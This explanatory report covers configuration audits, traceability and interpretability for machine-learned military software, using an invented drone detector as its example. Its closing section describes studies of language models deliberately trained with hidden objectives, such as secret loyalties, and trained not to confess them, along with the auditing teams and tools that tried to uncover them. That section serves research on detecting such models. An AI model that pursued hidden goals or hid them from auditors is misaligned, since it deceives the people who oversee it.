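# Configuration Audits and Requirements Traceability for Machine-Learned Military Software

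## What do configuration audits, traceability and change boards do?

Armed forces and their suppliers use configuration management to keep products, including ships, radios and software, consistent with their requirements and the documents that describe them. When a military accepts or changes software, it relies largely on three controls. *Configuration audits* are formal checks that an item performs as its specification requires and matches its documents. *Requirements traceability* is a set of recorded links, in both directions, between each requirement and the parts of the product that implement it and the tests that verify it. A *configuration control board* is the group that approves or rejects changes once a description of the product has official standing.

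The military needed configuration management before it had software. Its equipment stays in service for decades while parts wear out and go out of production, so a replacement made years later has to fit. *Configuration Management Best Practices* (Duncan and Lager, 2014) suggests that Eli Whitney, who set out in 1798 to make muskets for the Army from interchangeable parts, may have been the first to use configuration management in American arms production. Parts are interchangeable only if somebody sets the description of each one and controls changes to it.

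In an invented example, an army orders a small reconnaissance drone with a camera, an autopilot and a vehicle detector, software that picks out armored vehicles in the camera's pictures. The army requires the detector to find at least 90 percent of the armored vehicles in view when the drone flies in daylight and clear weather, between 500 and 1,500 meters up. Programmers wrote the autopilot line by line, but the detector's behavior comes from training, in which a computer adjusts numbers until the software's answers match a set of examples. Configuration audits, traceability and change boards are easiest to understand on the autopilot, because engineers devised them for products like it.

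### Configuration items and baselines

The unit of control is the configuration item. *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a 2001 handbook from the US Department of Defense, defines it as any hardware, software or combination of both that serves an end use and that a program has designated for separate management. (The department has called itself the Department of War since late 2025, but the handbooks keep the older name.) On the drone, the program office might designate the airframe, the camera, the autopilot software and the detector software. Smaller parts are controlled too. According to the handbook, every part, "down to the lowest bolt, nut and screw", has an organization in the supply chain that is responsible for its documents.

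A baseline is an approved description of an item at a fixed point in time, and changing it requires a formal procedure. Programs normally set three baselines. The functional baseline states what the whole system must do, such as how long the drone flies, how far its radio reaches and that it locates armored vehicles, and how the supplier must demonstrate it. The allocated baseline divides those demands among the items, so that the camera gets a required resolution and the detector gets its required 90 percent. The product baseline describes the item as built, in drawings and parts lists for hardware and in design documents and source code for software. If the documents conflict, the Department of Defense ranks functional ones above allocated ones and allocated ones above product ones. A drawing that contradicts the specification is therefore wrong, even if the factory followed it exactly.

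These baselines mark the stages of a program. The army sets the functional baseline by approving the system specification, and the program allocates requirements to items. The contractor then designs, builds and tests, and may freely revise its own drawings and code while doing so. When testing ends, auditors check the item's performance and then its documents. Passing the document check sets the product baseline. The army fields the item, and from then on anyone who wants to change the approved description must submit a proposal.

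### The two audits

*MIL-HDBK-61A* defines a functional configuration audit as a "formal examination of functional characteristics" to verify that an item has met the requirements in its functional or allocated documents. It defines a physical configuration audit as a formal examination of the "as-built" item against its technical documentation, to establish or verify the product baseline.

In a functional audit, the auditors mostly read records. They compare the specification with test plans, test results and problem reports, and can call for more tests if the records fall short. Auditors using the checklist in NASA's software audit guidance, *SWE-084*, check whether the project verified every requirement, whether engineers ran an analysis or simulation where tests could not settle a performance figure, and whether the results support the claim. They also check that the release contains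 all approved changes and no unapproved departures from the requirements. NASA advises that auditors should have no direct responsibility for the software, and reminds planners that an audit covers only a sample of the records.

A mismatch between software and its specification can destroy a mission. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a ground program produced thruster data in pound-seconds instead of the newton-seconds its specification required. The investigators' recommendations included an audit of specification compliance for all data passed between the agency's laboratory and its contractor.

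A functional audit checks an item against its specification, not the user's needs, so a drone built to a badly chosen specification can pass. The Department of Defense uses this distinction to decide who pays for a fix. If the item falls short of the approved specification, the contractor must fix it under the existing contract. If it meets the specification but still disappoints the troops, the remedy is usually a change proposal or a new contract.

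In the physical audit of a computer program, auditors compare the delivered version with its technical descriptions, code listings and manuals. They check whether the code reflects the design and whether every delivered file is the version listed in the records. The audit is meant to make long-term support possible, because if the records are wrong, maintainers order the wrong spares or design an upgrade for a configuration that does not exist. The Department of Defense concedes that records become inaccurate in service through unauthorized changes, cannibalized parts, overwork and carelessness, and that maintainers sometimes have to reinspect a unit before they can repair it.

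Auditors often wait for the first production units before doing a physical audit of hardware, because a prototype may differ from what the factory will make. Software has no manufacturing step, so the version that passes the functional audit normally becomes the version that ships, and auditors may hold the physical and functional audits together.

### Where the rules come from

Both audits took their present shape in American military practice around 1970. The Electronic Systems Division's *Guide for Technical Reviews and Audits* (1971) was written for an Air Force organization that bought electronic systems. It set out four reviews, during which the requirements and design mature, followed by the two audits and a final qualification review. The guide applied two military standards, MIL-STD-499 on systems engineering and MIL-STD-483 on configuration management. It also treated computer programs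 as configuration items in their own right and added steps for them. For example, the contractor had to brief the audit team on every requirement the program had failed to meet and propose a solution to each.

MIL-STD-973 later replaced MIL-STD-483 and related standards, and by 2001 the Department of Defense had cancelled them all because of a reform of military procurement. Before the reform, the government typically took control of the detailed design and conducted both the functional and physical audits itself. Under the reform, it bought to performance specifications wherever it could, so it kept the functional audit and often left the physical audit to the contractor. The department still called an internal physical audit essential in those cases.

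The Department of Defense (2020) issued the current handbook, *MIL-HDBK-61B*, on April 7, 2020, with the warning that it "is for guidance only and cannot be cited as a requirement". The American National Standards Institute's web store now lists a 61B(1) as the latest version of the handbook, titled *Configuration Management Guidance*, but the listing has no date or description of the changes.

Configuration management requirements become binding mainly through contracts. The industry standard, SAE International's *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019), sets out principles for five functions: planning, identification of items, change management, status accounting (recording each item's current configuration) and audit. A buyer can turn those principles into contract terms. A companion standard, SAE International's *EIA649_1A Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*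 (2020), provides ready-made requirements that the buyer trims to fit the program. Another standard in the family covers aeronautics and space. Distributors still listed 649C and the defense companion as current in the first half of 2026.

DoD Instruction 5000.88, of November 2020, requires programs to manage configurations digitally, with automated tools that track changes and keep an audit trail. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's acquisition university, shows no later version. So in 2026, policy requires a program manager to control configurations, the contract specifies how much control is needed, and a handbook offers advice.

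### Traceability on one requirement

Auditors use traceability links as a map. NASA's guidance is again unusually full, and its *SWE-052* requires project managers to keep links that people can follow in both directions. As a simple example, suppose the army wants the drone's autopilot to bring it home before its battery dies.

| Level | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The drone shall return to its launch point when its battery runs low. |
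| Software requirement | The autopilot shall command a return within two seconds after the charge falls below 20 percent. |
| Design component | Power monitor |
| Code | A function that reads the charge ten times a second, compares it with 20 and calls the return routine |
| Test | Engineers feed the autopilot a simulated charge that drops from 21 to 19 percent and time the command. |

An auditor can read down the table to confirm that what the army asked for was designed, coded and tested, and an engineer can read up from the code to find out why the function exists. If the army raises the threshold to 25 percent, an engineer can follow the links to the one number to change in the function, the test that needs new values and any manual that mentions the old figure. Real traces are more complicated, since one requirement may need several components and one component may serve several requirements.

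Gaps in the table are informative too. A requirement with no code beneath it means missing functionality, and a requirement with no test means that nobody has verified it. Code with no requirement above it is what NASA calls an "orphan". For example, an engineer might find a function in the autopilot that switches off the video link below 100 meters, though nothing in the design calls for it. A programmer may have had a sound reason that nobody wrote down, or the function may be left over from another product. Either way, the drone does something that no one asked for and probably no one has tested. NASA has the project team and its assurance staff decide whether the orphan is necessary. If it is, they add the missing requirement.

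According to NASA, one benefit of tracing is verifying that the system has no behaviors beyond those that a user requirement calls for. Engineers can make such a strong claim about the autopilot because its behavior comes in pieces that a person can list, read and match to a parent requirement.

NASA's traceability requirements depend on the class of software. For classes A to C, project managers must link requirements to design and design to code. For classes D and F, they may skip both links but must still link each requirement to its tests and to any known defects. NASA therefore already accepts tracing requirements directly to tests, without going through the design, for some conventional software.

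### Who decides on a change

Once a baseline exists, a contractor that wants to improve the product must first write an engineering change proposal, which describes the change, justifies it and states its expected effects. The proposal goes to the configuration control board, or change board for short.

The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Standard Process For Configuration Change Management (CCM)* (2024) describes how one large organization handles changes. Somebody first sends a brief change request, and the program office decides whether it deserves a full proposal. Specialists then assess the proposal's effects on cybersecurity and airworthiness, and a wider team comments before the board meets. The board's members come from engineering, test, logistics, training, production, contracting, finance, cybersecurity and configuration management. They advise the chair, normally the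 program manager, who approves, disapproves or defers the proposal. The center allots days to each step, and without overlaps or rejections these add up to 94 days from first request to notice of approval, including 30 for writing the proposal.

Much of what the board considers is routine. Duncan and Lager list costs and savings, schedules, test effort, warranties, documents that need revision, training material and the effect on connected products. The proposal also includes the checks that the change will need. Members may have test data, but they base their decision largely on a forecast of what the change will do.

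How closely a change is reviewed depends on its class. Under *MIL-HDBK-61A*, the Department of Defense sends class I changes, those that affect documents under government control, to a government board. For class II changes, a local government representative normally just confirms that the contractor has classified the change correctly. (The industry standard calls the two classes major and minor.) Even after approval, the contractor must wait for a change to the contract before starting work. Emergency changes move faster, and the Department of Defense gives 48 hours as a typical limit for the technical decision.

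### How training produces a detector

The drone's detector goes before the same auditors and the same board, but it is developed differently. Its developers start with aerial photographs, perhaps a few hundred thousand, and people draw a box around every armored vehicle in them. The developers also write a program, called a neural network, that uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn a picture's brightness values into a list of boxes, each with a score. The numbers it multiplies by are the *weights*. They are random at the start, so the boxes the program produces are random too.

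Training changes the weights. The computer runs the network on a photograph, compares its boxes with the ones that people drew, and computes an error. Calculus then gives the slope of the error for each weight, which is to say how much the error would rise or fall if that weight grew a little. The computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

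A toy model that multiplies its input by a single weight shows the arithmetic. If the input is 2, the right answer 1 and the weight 0.3, the output is 0.6 and the squared error is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (0.6 − 1) × 2 = −1.6. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.46, which raises the output to 0.92 and cuts the squared error to 0.0064. A real detector has millions of weights, and the computer repeats the step many thousands of times over the whole collection of photographs.

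The result is a file of numbers and a fairly short program that does the multiplying. Together they are a *trained model*, software whose behavior depends on numbers set in training rather than on rules people wrote. The detector may find tanks very well, but the file contains no line about tanks and nothing that corresponds to the 20 in the autopilot's battery function.

The controls were developed for software like the battery function. They all assume that people designed the behavior and that documents describe the design. This assumption is clear in the Department of Defense's aim for verification and audit, which is a high level of confidence in the configuration documentation. It is also clear in a rule from the 1971 guide that when an item fails a test, the contractor must find the cause and correct the design before the item is retested. That rule is reasonable for the autopilot,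 because an engineer can open the code, find the wrong number and replace it.

The detector's developers also made many design decisions, including the choice of photographs, network layout and step size, and they can document all of them. But they did not write the rule the finished detector uses to tell a tank from a truck, and they have no document that states it.

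## Can a requirement be traced into a trained model?

The trace for the drone's battery function ended at a piece of code, but the detector has no code about armored vehicles, so its trace has to end somewhere else. Much of the detailed work on this problem comes from civil aviation and its main software standard, DO-178C.

### What DO-178C requires

RTCA, an American standards body, published the first version of the standard in 1982. It finished the current version in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, according to *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). The standard grades software by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). The more severe the effect, the more objectives the developer has to meet.

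Developers start with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They refine these into an architecture and low-level requirements, from which a programmer can write the code "without further information". In the battery function's trace, the description of the code is detailed enough to serve as low-level requirements. Developers must be able to trace every high-level requirement to low-level requirements, code and tests, and trace each of those back. Some low-level requirements, such as reading the charge ten times a second, come from design decisions and don't trace to a high-level requirement. Developers must report these to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

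A trace can be as simple as a comment above a function that gives the number of a requirement, which Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) describe as typical in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*. The comment makes an engineer think of a reason for the code and shows a reviewer which requirement to check the code against, but it doesn't prove that the function is correct.

Under DO-178C, engineers also use tests to find code that no requirement calls for. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes the two steps. Engineers first check that their tests cover every requirement, then run those tests and record which parts of the code were exercised, a measure called structural coverage. Code that never ran points to a missing requirement or to behavior that nobody specified. This process could reveal the autopilot's stray function that switches off the video link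 below 100 meters, because no requirement gives testers a reason to trigger it.

Structural coverage can be measured more or less strictly. Suppose one line of a drone's autopilot code makes the drone turn back if its battery is low or its radio link is lost. Statement coverage requires one test that runs the line. Decision coverage requires a test in which the drone turns back and another in which it flies on. Modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest of the three, requires tests showing that each condition can trigger the return by itself: a low battery with a working radio link, a lost radio link with a full battery, and a case with neither problem.

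### Where the chain breaks

The detector's requirement is a good high-level requirement because testers can check it. The low-level requirements are harder to write. An engineer might begin by writing that an armored vehicle has tracks, a turret and a gun barrel. But the program receives only brightness values, so the engineer would have to define a barrel in terms of those values. The definition would have to cover barrels seen from every height, at every sun angle and half hidden by a tree, while excluding logs and drainpipes.

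Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers should expect this difficulty. If they could break the problem into parts that precise, they could program the parts by hand and would not need a neural network. In computer vision, networks outperformed decades of human engineering because training found better ways to divide up the problem. The difficulty therefore comes from the task and may not arise when a network does an easier one.

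Some networks have easier tasks. One airborne collision-avoidance system looks up its advice in precalculated tables, which are too large for certified aircraft computers to store easily. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers use networks to compress these tables. Every table entry already has a right answer, so engineers can check the network against it. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) suggests that developers may be able to show that networks of this kind have no unintended functions. Cofer's employer, Collins Aerospace, has built another simple network, which recommends cruising altitudes. Cofer ranks perception, the drone detector's task, among the hardest applications to verify.

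The chain also breaks at the weights. Training adjusted all of them together to reduce one overall error, and the network uses practically all of them on every picture, whether it shows a tank, a truck or an empty field. The toy model's weight moved to 0.46 because that lowered the error, and no requirement calls for 0.46. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that people cannot in practice map such values to specific functions, and that developers therefore cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives for a trained model. (Interpretability researchers try to recover such functions after training.)

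Aircraft software already uses configuration data, which are files of numbers that change its behavior without changing its code, and DO-178C has rules for them. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating a model's weights this way but rejected the idea, because developers would have to verify all the behavior that results from the file's contents. They can do that for a small table, but not for millions of weights that nobody can interpret.

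### Why structural coverage fails too

A detector reaches full structural coverage almost automatically. Its program loops through multiplications and additions, with few branches that depend on what the picture shows, so it runs nearly the same code on a photograph of empty sea as on one of a tank column. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of their test networks, and those ten were enough to execute every line of code in each network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that a single test case can be enough.

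In the autopilot, a line of code that never runs during testing can reveal a function nobody wanted. But suppose the detector has learned to treat any long, thin shadow as a gun barrel. That behavior has no code of its own. It is spread through weights that the program uses on every picture, so a coverage report will look perfect whether or not the behavior is there.

Pei and colleagues proposed a replacement called neuron coverage. A neuron, one of the network's small computing units, counts as covered if its output rises above a set threshold in at least one test. With the same ten inputs, neuron coverage never exceeded 34 percent, so it is at least harder to satisfy, although the complete test set for one of their datasets reached 100 percent. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites researchers who later doubted whether higher neuron coverage was a meaningful goal and found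 that pursuing it produced fewer test inputs.

Even a better measure of this kind would not tell an auditor which requirement, if any, lies behind a neuron that stayed inactive during testing. The neuron has nothing an engineer could look up, whereas an engineer can read an unexecuted line of autopilot code and look for the requirement behind it.

### Out of reach, or irrelevant?

SAE International and EUROCAE have run a joint committee on machine learning in aviation since 2019. In April 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns, which SAE sells as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE as *ER-022*. EUROCAE calls the statement a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". The committee summarized its concerns for American regulators in a 2025 slide deck about its draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In conventional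 software, people produce a design that others can audit, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the machine develops the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

Cofer goes further in one of the 2023 slides, which reads "Traceability objectives are irrelevant", on the grounds that layers, neurons, weights and even individual lines of code do not represent design choices that lead back to specific requirements. If that is right, better tools for meeting the objectives would not help, because meeting them would achieve nothing. A contractor could link every weight in the detector to "find armored vehicles" in an afternoon, but a reviewer would learn nothing from the complete trace matrix.

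Cofer's argument holds for the inside of the model, but not for the requirement, the training pictures and the tests, which people chose. The later paper with Bezzecchi and Fabre makes a milder claim, that uninterpretable weights limit direct trace links. It also reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects developers to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements. For a vision model, it is hard to see how they could do this except by comparing the model's outputs with the requirement.

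Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel stay within DO-178C by treating the trained model itself as the low-level requirements, just as developers already treat a design model when they generate code from it. The code is then easy to trace to the model, but the link between the model and the high-level requirements is still missing. The approach works at level D, which covers software whose failure would have minor effects, because DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at that level and so doesn't require anyone to account for the missing link.

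The link matters at level C. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe a level C system they built to read airport signs through an aircraft's camera. Different people developed its two networks, using different designs and images from different flight simulators, and a conventional program blocks the output when the networks disagree. Of the 23 objectives they analyzed, the developers met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model instead of the final code. They justified the other five, including the trace from low-level to high-level requirements, by citing the two-network design.

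That design gives a regulator a reason to tolerate the missing trace, because two networks built separately should seldom make the same mistake. The strength of that reason depends on how often they do. The developers let the system give an output when the two networks' boxes overlapped by at least 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold they chose to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time. The threshold controls how often the system gives no output, but it is little evidence of how often both networks are wrong together.

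### Tracing through other artifacts

Aravantinos and Diehl accept that low-level requirements disappear and propose replacements for them. Low-level requirements and the architecture give a programmer everything needed to write the code. The software that trains a network needs the training data, the network's layout and the learning settings, such as the error formula, step size and random seed, so Aravantinos and Diehl trace to those. The test set replaces the high-level tests, although nobody expects a network to pass every case. Low-level tests are dropped because there are no low-level requirements to check.

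Linking a requirement to training data is difficult. If a function must recognize obstacles in cities, every training picture will show a city, so linking the requirement to the whole collection doesn't justify including any particular picture. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a "domain coverage model," which breaks "urban" into situations such as one-way streets and roundabouts and links each picture to one of them. The breakdown is too coarse if too many pictures belong to one situation and too fine if too few do. Aravantinos and Diehl don't define "too many" or "too few," and they let engineers write the breakdown after seeing the data, which is unusual for a requirement.

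Usually the only justification for the layout and settings is that they worked. Developers try one version, test it and try another. Aravantinos and Diehl would link each version to the previous one and its score, so that a reviewer can see whether each change was an improvement. They admit that a developer could cheat by delivering only the final version and calling it a lucky first try. They suggest limiting how much may change between versions, such as one new layer at a time, but concede that this might be too restrictive in practice.

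The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the anonymous reviews in full. One reviewer praised the version-by-version traces but objected that linking requirements to training data "does not give any confidence" that the network will meet its requirements. That is true, but a comment linking a function to a requirement doesn't make the function correct either. With a conventional trace, though, someone checking the software can follow the link to the code and compare it with the requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl's trace leads instead to the pictures the developers gave the network, and the person checking still has to guess what the network learned from them.

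### A substitute chain for the drone's detector

The drone program could still build a useful chain from these materials. The entries below are invented.

| Link | Entry for the detector | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Find at least 90 percent of armored vehicles in view, in daylight and clear weather, from 500 to 1,500 meters up. | The standard to meet |
| Data requirement | Pictures shall cover five height bands, four kinds of terrain, morning to evening light, vehicles in the open and under nets, and trucks and farm machinery. | Origin: why developers collected these pictures |
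| Dataset | Version 7, with 300,000 pictures tagged by height, terrain, light and contents | Origin: what developers trained the network on |
| Training run | Program version, network layout, step size, random seed and dataset version | Origin: how the weights came about |
| Model version | Detector 3.2, the file of weights from that run | Origin: which run produced the file |
| Test result | The detector found 93 percent of 4,000 armored vehicles in pictures kept from the developers. | Behavior: measured but not explained |

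The first link depends on judgment. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats demands on the data, such as its sources, volume and quality, as testable obligations. But someone has to decide which conditions matter, and that person needs to know the system's requirements. According to *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), organizations often do not share those requirements with the model's developers. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, has an objective for this link that developers trace the model's requirements to those of the whole system. Werner and colleagues still describe tracing between the two as a key challenge.

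Tracing data requirements to data works better. In the runway-sign study, developers tagged each image with its airport, weather, time of day and camera position. A tool then linked every data requirement to its images and counted them, finding, for example, 228 in fair weather and only 48 in snow. The counts for time of day add up to 552, the same as the number of images with a distance tag. The counts for the four kinds of weather add up to only 480, so 72 images seem to have no weather tag. With this kind of trace, a reviewer can find such a gap in a minute, but would probably never find it by looking through the images. But the tags cover only what people thought of. If the detector depends on dust behind a moving vehicle and nobody tagged dust, a reviewer will not see that in the counts.

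Good records can also connect the dataset to the training run and the run to the model. EASA expects developers to document the whole path from raw data to deployed model, so that engineers can look for the cause when something goes wrong. Existing tools record versions and settings well enough, but *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) finds that they give limited insight into how individual examples affect training. The paper defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a pipeline used its data, and distinguishes it from explainability, which concerns why a model decides as it does. The drone's chain provides a lot of traceability but no explainability.

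Test results are the only link between a requirement and a trained model that describes the model's behavior, and software can check that link automatically. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) proposes a format that connects each requirement to a metric and each metric to a test result, and rejects circular links so that no requirement can justify itself. None of the earlier work on machine-learning testing that it cites had defined such a chain. The format works for a trained model because it connects requirements to results without using the model's weights.

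Suppose troops report that detector 3.2 marks combine harvesters as tanks. An engineer can follow the chain back to dataset version 7 and find that only a dozen of its 300,000 pictures show harvesters. That is a good lead, but to confirm it the developers have to add harvester pictures, retrain the detector and test it again.

The chain has the same limit when the army changes a requirement. If the army raises the maximum height to 2,000 meters, the developers can use the links to find the data requirement to amend, the pictures to collect and the tests to add, but not a weight to change. They have to retrain the detector, which may alter any of its weights, including those that made it work at 500 meters.

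### What "traceable" means in defense policy

"Traceable" is also one of the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, but the word has a different meaning there. Under this principle, the relevant personnel must have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". A program can work toward that by training its staff and keeping good documents, without linking any requirement to a component. A program with a complete trace matrix could still fail the principle if the people who use the system don't understand it.

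The traceability principle appears in section 3.5.4 of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams. The guidebook also gives its own definition of traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an algorithm came to behave as it does. When a contractor calls its detector traceable, an auditor should ask whether the contractor means that the model is linked to requirements, that its history is recorded, or that the staff are well informed.

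The guidebook recommends two documents to support traceability. A model card describes a model, its purpose and its known problems. A data card summarizes the training data. According to the Department of Defense, a well-written model card should be all testers need to "trace model performance from system requirements to output".

For the drone, that is true in a narrow sense. The card for detector 3.2 could report the 93 percent result, break it down by height and terrain, and warn that the detector often misses vehicles under nets. An auditor could compare those figures with the required 90 percent if the tests used the conditions in the requirement. The auditor could not use the card to trace the requirement through the model to a particular box on a particular picture because, as the guidebook notes, the parameters of such models have no natural interpretation.

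Its claim about data cards is harder to accept. It suggests that testers should be able to use one to "trace features of the training data to the model's outputs". If a data card shows few pictures of snow and the detector does badly in snow, the two are probably connected. But the card can't confirm this, and as with the harvesters, the developers would have to retrain the model to find out.

Real cards may also fall short of the well-written ones the guidebook assumes. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) found that model cards and datasheets can contain a lot of information relevant to requirements, but that inconsistency between them complicates traceability. The study used exemplary documents, so ordinary ones may well be worse.

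The guidebook adds that traceability "does not come automatically" with most models. It tells testers to plan for records of the development methods and the origin of the data, for instrumentation, and for techniques that help explain the model's outputs. That advice is sounder than the claim that a card should be sufficient. A card works best as an index, and the drone's card would be more useful to an auditor if it listed the requirement's number, the dataset version and the test report together.

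## What does inspecting the weights reveal?

An auditor who cannot trace a requirement into the drone's detector can still read its weights file, but the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) suggests that this is unlikely to help. The report warns that a person cannot judge whether a neural network is safe by looking at its code, and that traditional design and code reviews may provide little evidence.

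The Department of Defense wants testers to look inside the models they test. Its 2025 test guidebook notes that testers can try only a small fraction of possible inputs, so a model may pass by luck. Decision makers therefore need evidence that it reaches its answers "for the right reasons". A detector that recognized tanks by the ruts they leave in mud would do well in tests on soft ground but fail on a paved road.

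### Different numbers, same behavior

A typical unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A small network might have one input, x, and one such unit, whose output it multiplies by a second weight. If the two weights are 3 and 2, the network computes 2 × relu(3x). If they are 6 and 1, it computes 1 × relu(6x). An input of 1 gives 6 in both cases, and an input of −1 gives 0. The outputs match for every other input too, because both expressions equal 6 × relu(x). Any two positive weights whose product is 6 give the same outputs.

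With a second unit added, the network computes 2 × relu(3x) + 5 × relu(−x). Swapping the two units moves every weight to a new place in the file but doesn't change the sum. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and a layer of 50 has about 3 × 10^64. Two detectors could therefore have different numbers throughout their weight files and still draw the same boxes on every picture.

Conversely, changing a single number can greatly change a network's behavior. Changing the 3 in the first network to −3 gives 2 × relu(−3x), which returns zero for every positive input and a positive number for every negative one. Only the output for x = 0 stays the same. In a detector, the last layer commonly adds a constant to each armored-vehicle score. Lowering that constant far enough stops the detector from reporting armored vehicles in any picture, even though its millions of other weights are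 unchanged.

Ordinary code has both properties to some degree, since programmers can rename variables and reorder functions without changing what a program does, and one wrong character can break it. But a reviewer can tell what will happen if the autopilot's battery threshold changes from 20 to 2, whereas they have to run the model to find out what happens if one of the detector's weights changes from 0.46 to −0.46.

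### One feature, many units

Reading weights would still be feasible if each unit stood for one thing, such as a gun barrel or a wheel. Some units do, but many respond to a mixture of unrelated things, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains. The paper, from Claude developer Anthropic, uses the word "feature" for a meaningful building block of a model's computation. The usual explanation for mixed units is that a model has to represent more features than it has units, so it spreads each feature across several of them.

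Suppose a network stores three features in two units, representing a tank by the values (1, 0), a truck by (−0.5, 0.87) and a long shadow by (−0.5, −0.87). Someone who looks only at the first unit and reads −0.5 cannot tell a truck from a shadow. When a truck and a shadow appear together, the network adds their values to get (−1, 0). A picture with all three features gives (0, 0), the same as an empty field. The scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together, which is true of most things a network has to recognize.

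### What interpretability tools recover

The simplest tools in the guidebook explain one output at a time. A saliency map shows which parts of a picture would change the output most if they changed slightly. Another method, LIME, alters the picture many times, records the outputs and fits a simple linear formula to them. Either might show that the detector's score for one tank depends mostly on its shadow, but not how the detector computed the score from the shadow.

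To build a feature dictionary, a more ambitious method, researchers record the activity of a model's units on many inputs. They then train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild that activity using only a few features at a time from a long list. Given enough examples from the two-unit network, the second network should learn the three directions and activate the "truck" feature when the units' values are −0.5 and 0.87. People or another model then name each feature based on the inputs that activate it.

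Circuit tracing also tries to show how features produce an output. Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for part of a language model, made of features that imitate what the original units compute. The substitute had up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial product. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of the active features and how strongly each one drives the next. Pruning the graph typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by a fifth. To test the graph, they alter some of the features in the original model. The model's output generally changes as the graph predicts, with some deviations.

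One of their graphs shows how the small model completes an invented acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model writes "DAG". In the graph, each of the last three words connects to features that promote that word's first letter, and those features connect to a feature for "say DAG". The graph gives something like the design explanation that an auditor wants, but only for this one answer.

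Researchers at several organizations have since reproduced the method on openly available models. A joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others compares the graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The substitute features can also misrepresent the original. For example, other researchers have evidence that language models add using a helix-shaped representation of numbers, whereas the graphs show something more like a lookup table. In many cases the features miss so much of the computation that researchers cannot trace it.

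These tools explain only part of a model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues' best-known figure is that the largest substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word, or piece of a word, as the original on 50 percent of prompts. To leave out easy prompts, they picked ones that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. But the figure measures only whether the outputs match, and a substitute can produce the same output through a different computation. Anthropic's companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a more direct estimate: researchers got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the work, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

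Work in 2026 has extended the tools without changing that picture much. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights into simple parts, including weights in the attention layers, which move information between words and which circuit tracing mostly leaves unexplained. The paper says that larger models will probably need better methods. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) similarly split the weights of Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. Such a split is not unique without further constraints, so they tie each part to the features that it reads or writes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies circuit tracing to a model that takes pictures as well as text, which is closer to the drone's detector, but human experts still have to derive the final circuit from each graph.

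The guidebook's statement that a human "cannot know why an ML model gives the answers it does" is therefore a little out of date, because people can now find out a good deal about why a model gives some of its answers. An engineer might use a feature dictionary to discover that the drone's detector relies on shadows, for example. But an audit usually has to show that the detector doesn't rely on anything of that kind, and a tool that leaves much of the computation unexplained cannot show that.

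### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic published a test of model inspection in which four teams investigated a language model that its developers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, using feature dictionaries, searches of the training data and pointed questions. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

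In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested different sets of tools separately. They started with a language model of 70 billion weights and made 56 versions, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained every version not to confess. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and had to end each run with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess described the behavior, which is generous scoring.

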